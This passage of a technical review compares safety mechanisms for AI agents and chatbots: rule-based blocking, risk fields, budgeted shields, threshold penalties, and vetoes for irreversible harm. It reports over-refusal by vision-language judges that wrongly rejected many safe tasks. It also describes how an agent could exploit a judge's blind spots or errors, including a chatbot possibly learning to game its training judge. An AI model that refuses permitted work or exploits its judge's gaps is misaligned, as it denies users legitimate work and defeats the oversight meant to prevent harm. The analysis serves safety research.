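Both scores contributed to the result. On ASSE-Security, removing the hazard score cut the share of unsafe runs that were stopped to 37.5%, and removing the accumulated-risk score raised the false-alarm rate to 24.9%. In a live test, an agent based on GPT-5.1 handled 35 of 48 unsafe cases safely with DreamGuard, up from 9, and completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks, down from 49.

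NEXUS relies mainly on written rules. If a plan breaks two or more critical rules, the system blocks it. If it breaks exactly one, the calibrated risk score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. Using the score this way raised the share of correct responses on the 128 test plans from 36.7% to 64.1%, by correctly changing 35 requests for confirmation into blocks. The score was poor at detecting unsafe plans on its own, catching only 37.9% of them, compared with 94.2% for the rules.

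### Rejecting a task or steering around the hazard

Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, built a robot system that first decides whether to do a task. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene, and rejects tasks that could cause harm whatever path the robot takes, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. For other tasks, it names pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the position to avoid, such as a coffee cup above a laptop.

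The system then uses a depth camera to turn each warning into a risk field around the real objects, and a controller steers the robot away from the field. This has the same advantage as a reward penalty, though it isn't strictly one, because the robot can still finish the task by a different route.

GPT-4o, the judge in these experiments, correctly rejected all 96 attempts at three dangerous tasks. The difficulty was keeping it from rejecting other tasks too. In the table, "structured choices" means the model had to select from a fixed set of safety functions, such as rejecting the task or avoiding the space above an object.

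| Information and format | Preventable hazards wrongly rejected | Safe tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Image, free-form answer | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Text description, structured choices | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Image, structured choices | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

The format may matter less for newer judges. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 and three other recent models rejected no acceptable tasks even with an ordinary prompt.

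The second stage was less reliable than the first. On the three tasks with preventable hazards, the robot finished without entering a danger zone in 80%, 60% and 58% of simulated runs. A robot that only avoided collisions did so in 0%, 10% and 0%. The reported overall figure of 81.4% also includes three tasks without hazards. All the rejections came from three rather clear-cut tasks, so the experiment gives little evidence about cases near the line between the two stages.

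### A shield that enforces a budget

A strict shield allows only Plan C, even if the company accepts a 2% risk. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a shield with a budget on expected cost. The agent tracks its remaining budget and proposes a probability and a risk allowance for each action. A cost critic estimates the lowest possible future cost after each action, and the shield raises any lower allowance to that estimate. If the average allowance then exceeds the remaining budget, the shield shifts probability to the safest action until the average fits.

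Suppose the planner proposes Plan A every time, with a budget of 0.02. The shield replaces it with Plan C with probability

(0.05 − 0.02) / (0.05 − 0) = 0.6,

which meets the budget but earns only 5.8 points on average. If the planner proposes A 25% of the time and B 75%, the shield changes nothing and the average is 8.5. The shield enforces the limit from the start, and the planner still has to learn which mixture earns the most.

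The expected cost is at most the budget plus 2Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.02, an error of 0.0001 would allow an expected cost of up to twice the budget. In six simulated robot tasks, the agent mostly stayed within its budget during training, with occasional small violations. It earned less reward than some less safe methods in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards.

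The environment supplied exact costs in these tests. If a judge with a blind spot supplied them instead, the critic could predict the judge's verdicts perfectly (Δ = 0) and the agent could still cause unlimited harm of the kind the judge misses.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, combine a budget with a fixed penalty weight. Their method, CS-RLHF, trains a chatbot to maximise

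R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d).

The penalty is zero while the expected cost C(π) is within the limit d, and λ points for each unit above it. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one makes the database planner prefer the mixture of plans A and B whose expected cost is exactly the limit of 0.02, provided λ is above 50. At λ = 80, the mixture scores 8.5, Plan B scores 8 and Plan A scores 7.6.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of at least R_max / ε guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. For the database plans, this rule requires a weight of 10,000 to keep the excess within 0.001, although 50 is enough. A large weight protects against some scale errors. If the judge halves every risk, a planner with λ = 80 always picks Plan A, while one with λ = 1,000 picks Plan A 75% of the time. Both still exceed the true budget, because no weight can correct the judge's scale.

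Pandit and colleagues compared a chatbot trained with their method, CS-RLHF, to one trained with an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. On 120 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe-RLHF gave 22. The judge used to train the CS-RLHF chatbot also scored this test, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. Human raters found a smaller difference, preferring CS-RLHF for harmlessness in 59% of comparisons and for helpfulness in 54%, counting ties as half.

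The two chatbots also had different judges, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. A weight of 30 put every answer on the safe side of the judge's threshold but made many answers less helpful. The guarantee applies only to average cost, so a single answer can still be harmful.

### A veto for irreversible harm and a penalty for the rest

A common proposal is to veto irreversible harm and penalise everything else. Under this rule, no reward can justify destroying the customer records, while a false alarm about a short outage lowers a plan's score by only a few points. A company can also adjust the penalty for outages as it learns how much they cost, but it can't find the right penalty for permanent data loss by trial and error.

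The veto still needs a threshold, because a ban on any risk of permanent loss would leave only Plan C. Risks below the threshold should incur a penalty. Otherwise, with a 2% threshold, the planner would treat a 1.9% chance of losing the records as no worse than a 0.1% chance.

Irreversibility is also a poor measure of how bad a harm is. Sending an email with a spelling mistake is irreversible but does little harm, while a week-long outage can cost a company millions even if it later recovers. Earlier actions, such as deleting a backup, may affect whether a later harm is reversible. This is a reason to use a shield here instead of a veto on single actions.

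Someone must also decide which harms trigger a veto and which only incur a penalty. In NEXUS, people write the rules, and each step of a plan carries a label for irreversibility. Anyone can inspect these rules, but the system supports only seven tools. In the robot system, the vision-language model classifies harms case by case. This covers hazards that nobody listed, but it also leaves the tolerance for risk to the model. A reasonable compromise is for people to list the harms that always trigger a veto and for the judge to classify the rest, with a hold when its classification is uncertain.

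Judges may be worse at this sorting than at recognising danger. On 200 difficult plans from the NEXUS study, GPT-4o was good at separating safe from unsafe plans but chose the right one of four responses only 55.5% of the time. NEXUS blocked 30 of the 71 plans that should have been blocked, referred 35 to the user and allowed six. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but a veto-plus-penalty system depends on this kind of choice.

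Misclassifying a harm can do more damage under the combined rule than under a single penalty. Suppose the designer relies on the veto for permanent losses and sets the penalty weight for recoverable harm at 5. If the judge correctly estimates the risks of plans A and B but wrongly classes the loss of the records as recoverable, Plan A is worth 9.75 and Plan B 7.95, so the planner picks A. With a single penalty weight of 80, it would have picked B. The designer can prevent this by basing the penalty on the severity of the harm, whether or not the judge considers it reversible. The loss of the records then keeps its weight of 80, and the planner picks B despite the mistake.

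If the judge makes the opposite mistake and treats the temporary copy in Plan B as an irreversible privacy breach, the veto leaves only Plan C, and the company loses 5 points of reward. Someone will probably notice this mistake, because the agent stops and asks a person to run the migration. If the judge instead classes a permanent loss as recoverable, the agent carries on as usual, and the company may not find out until the records are gone.
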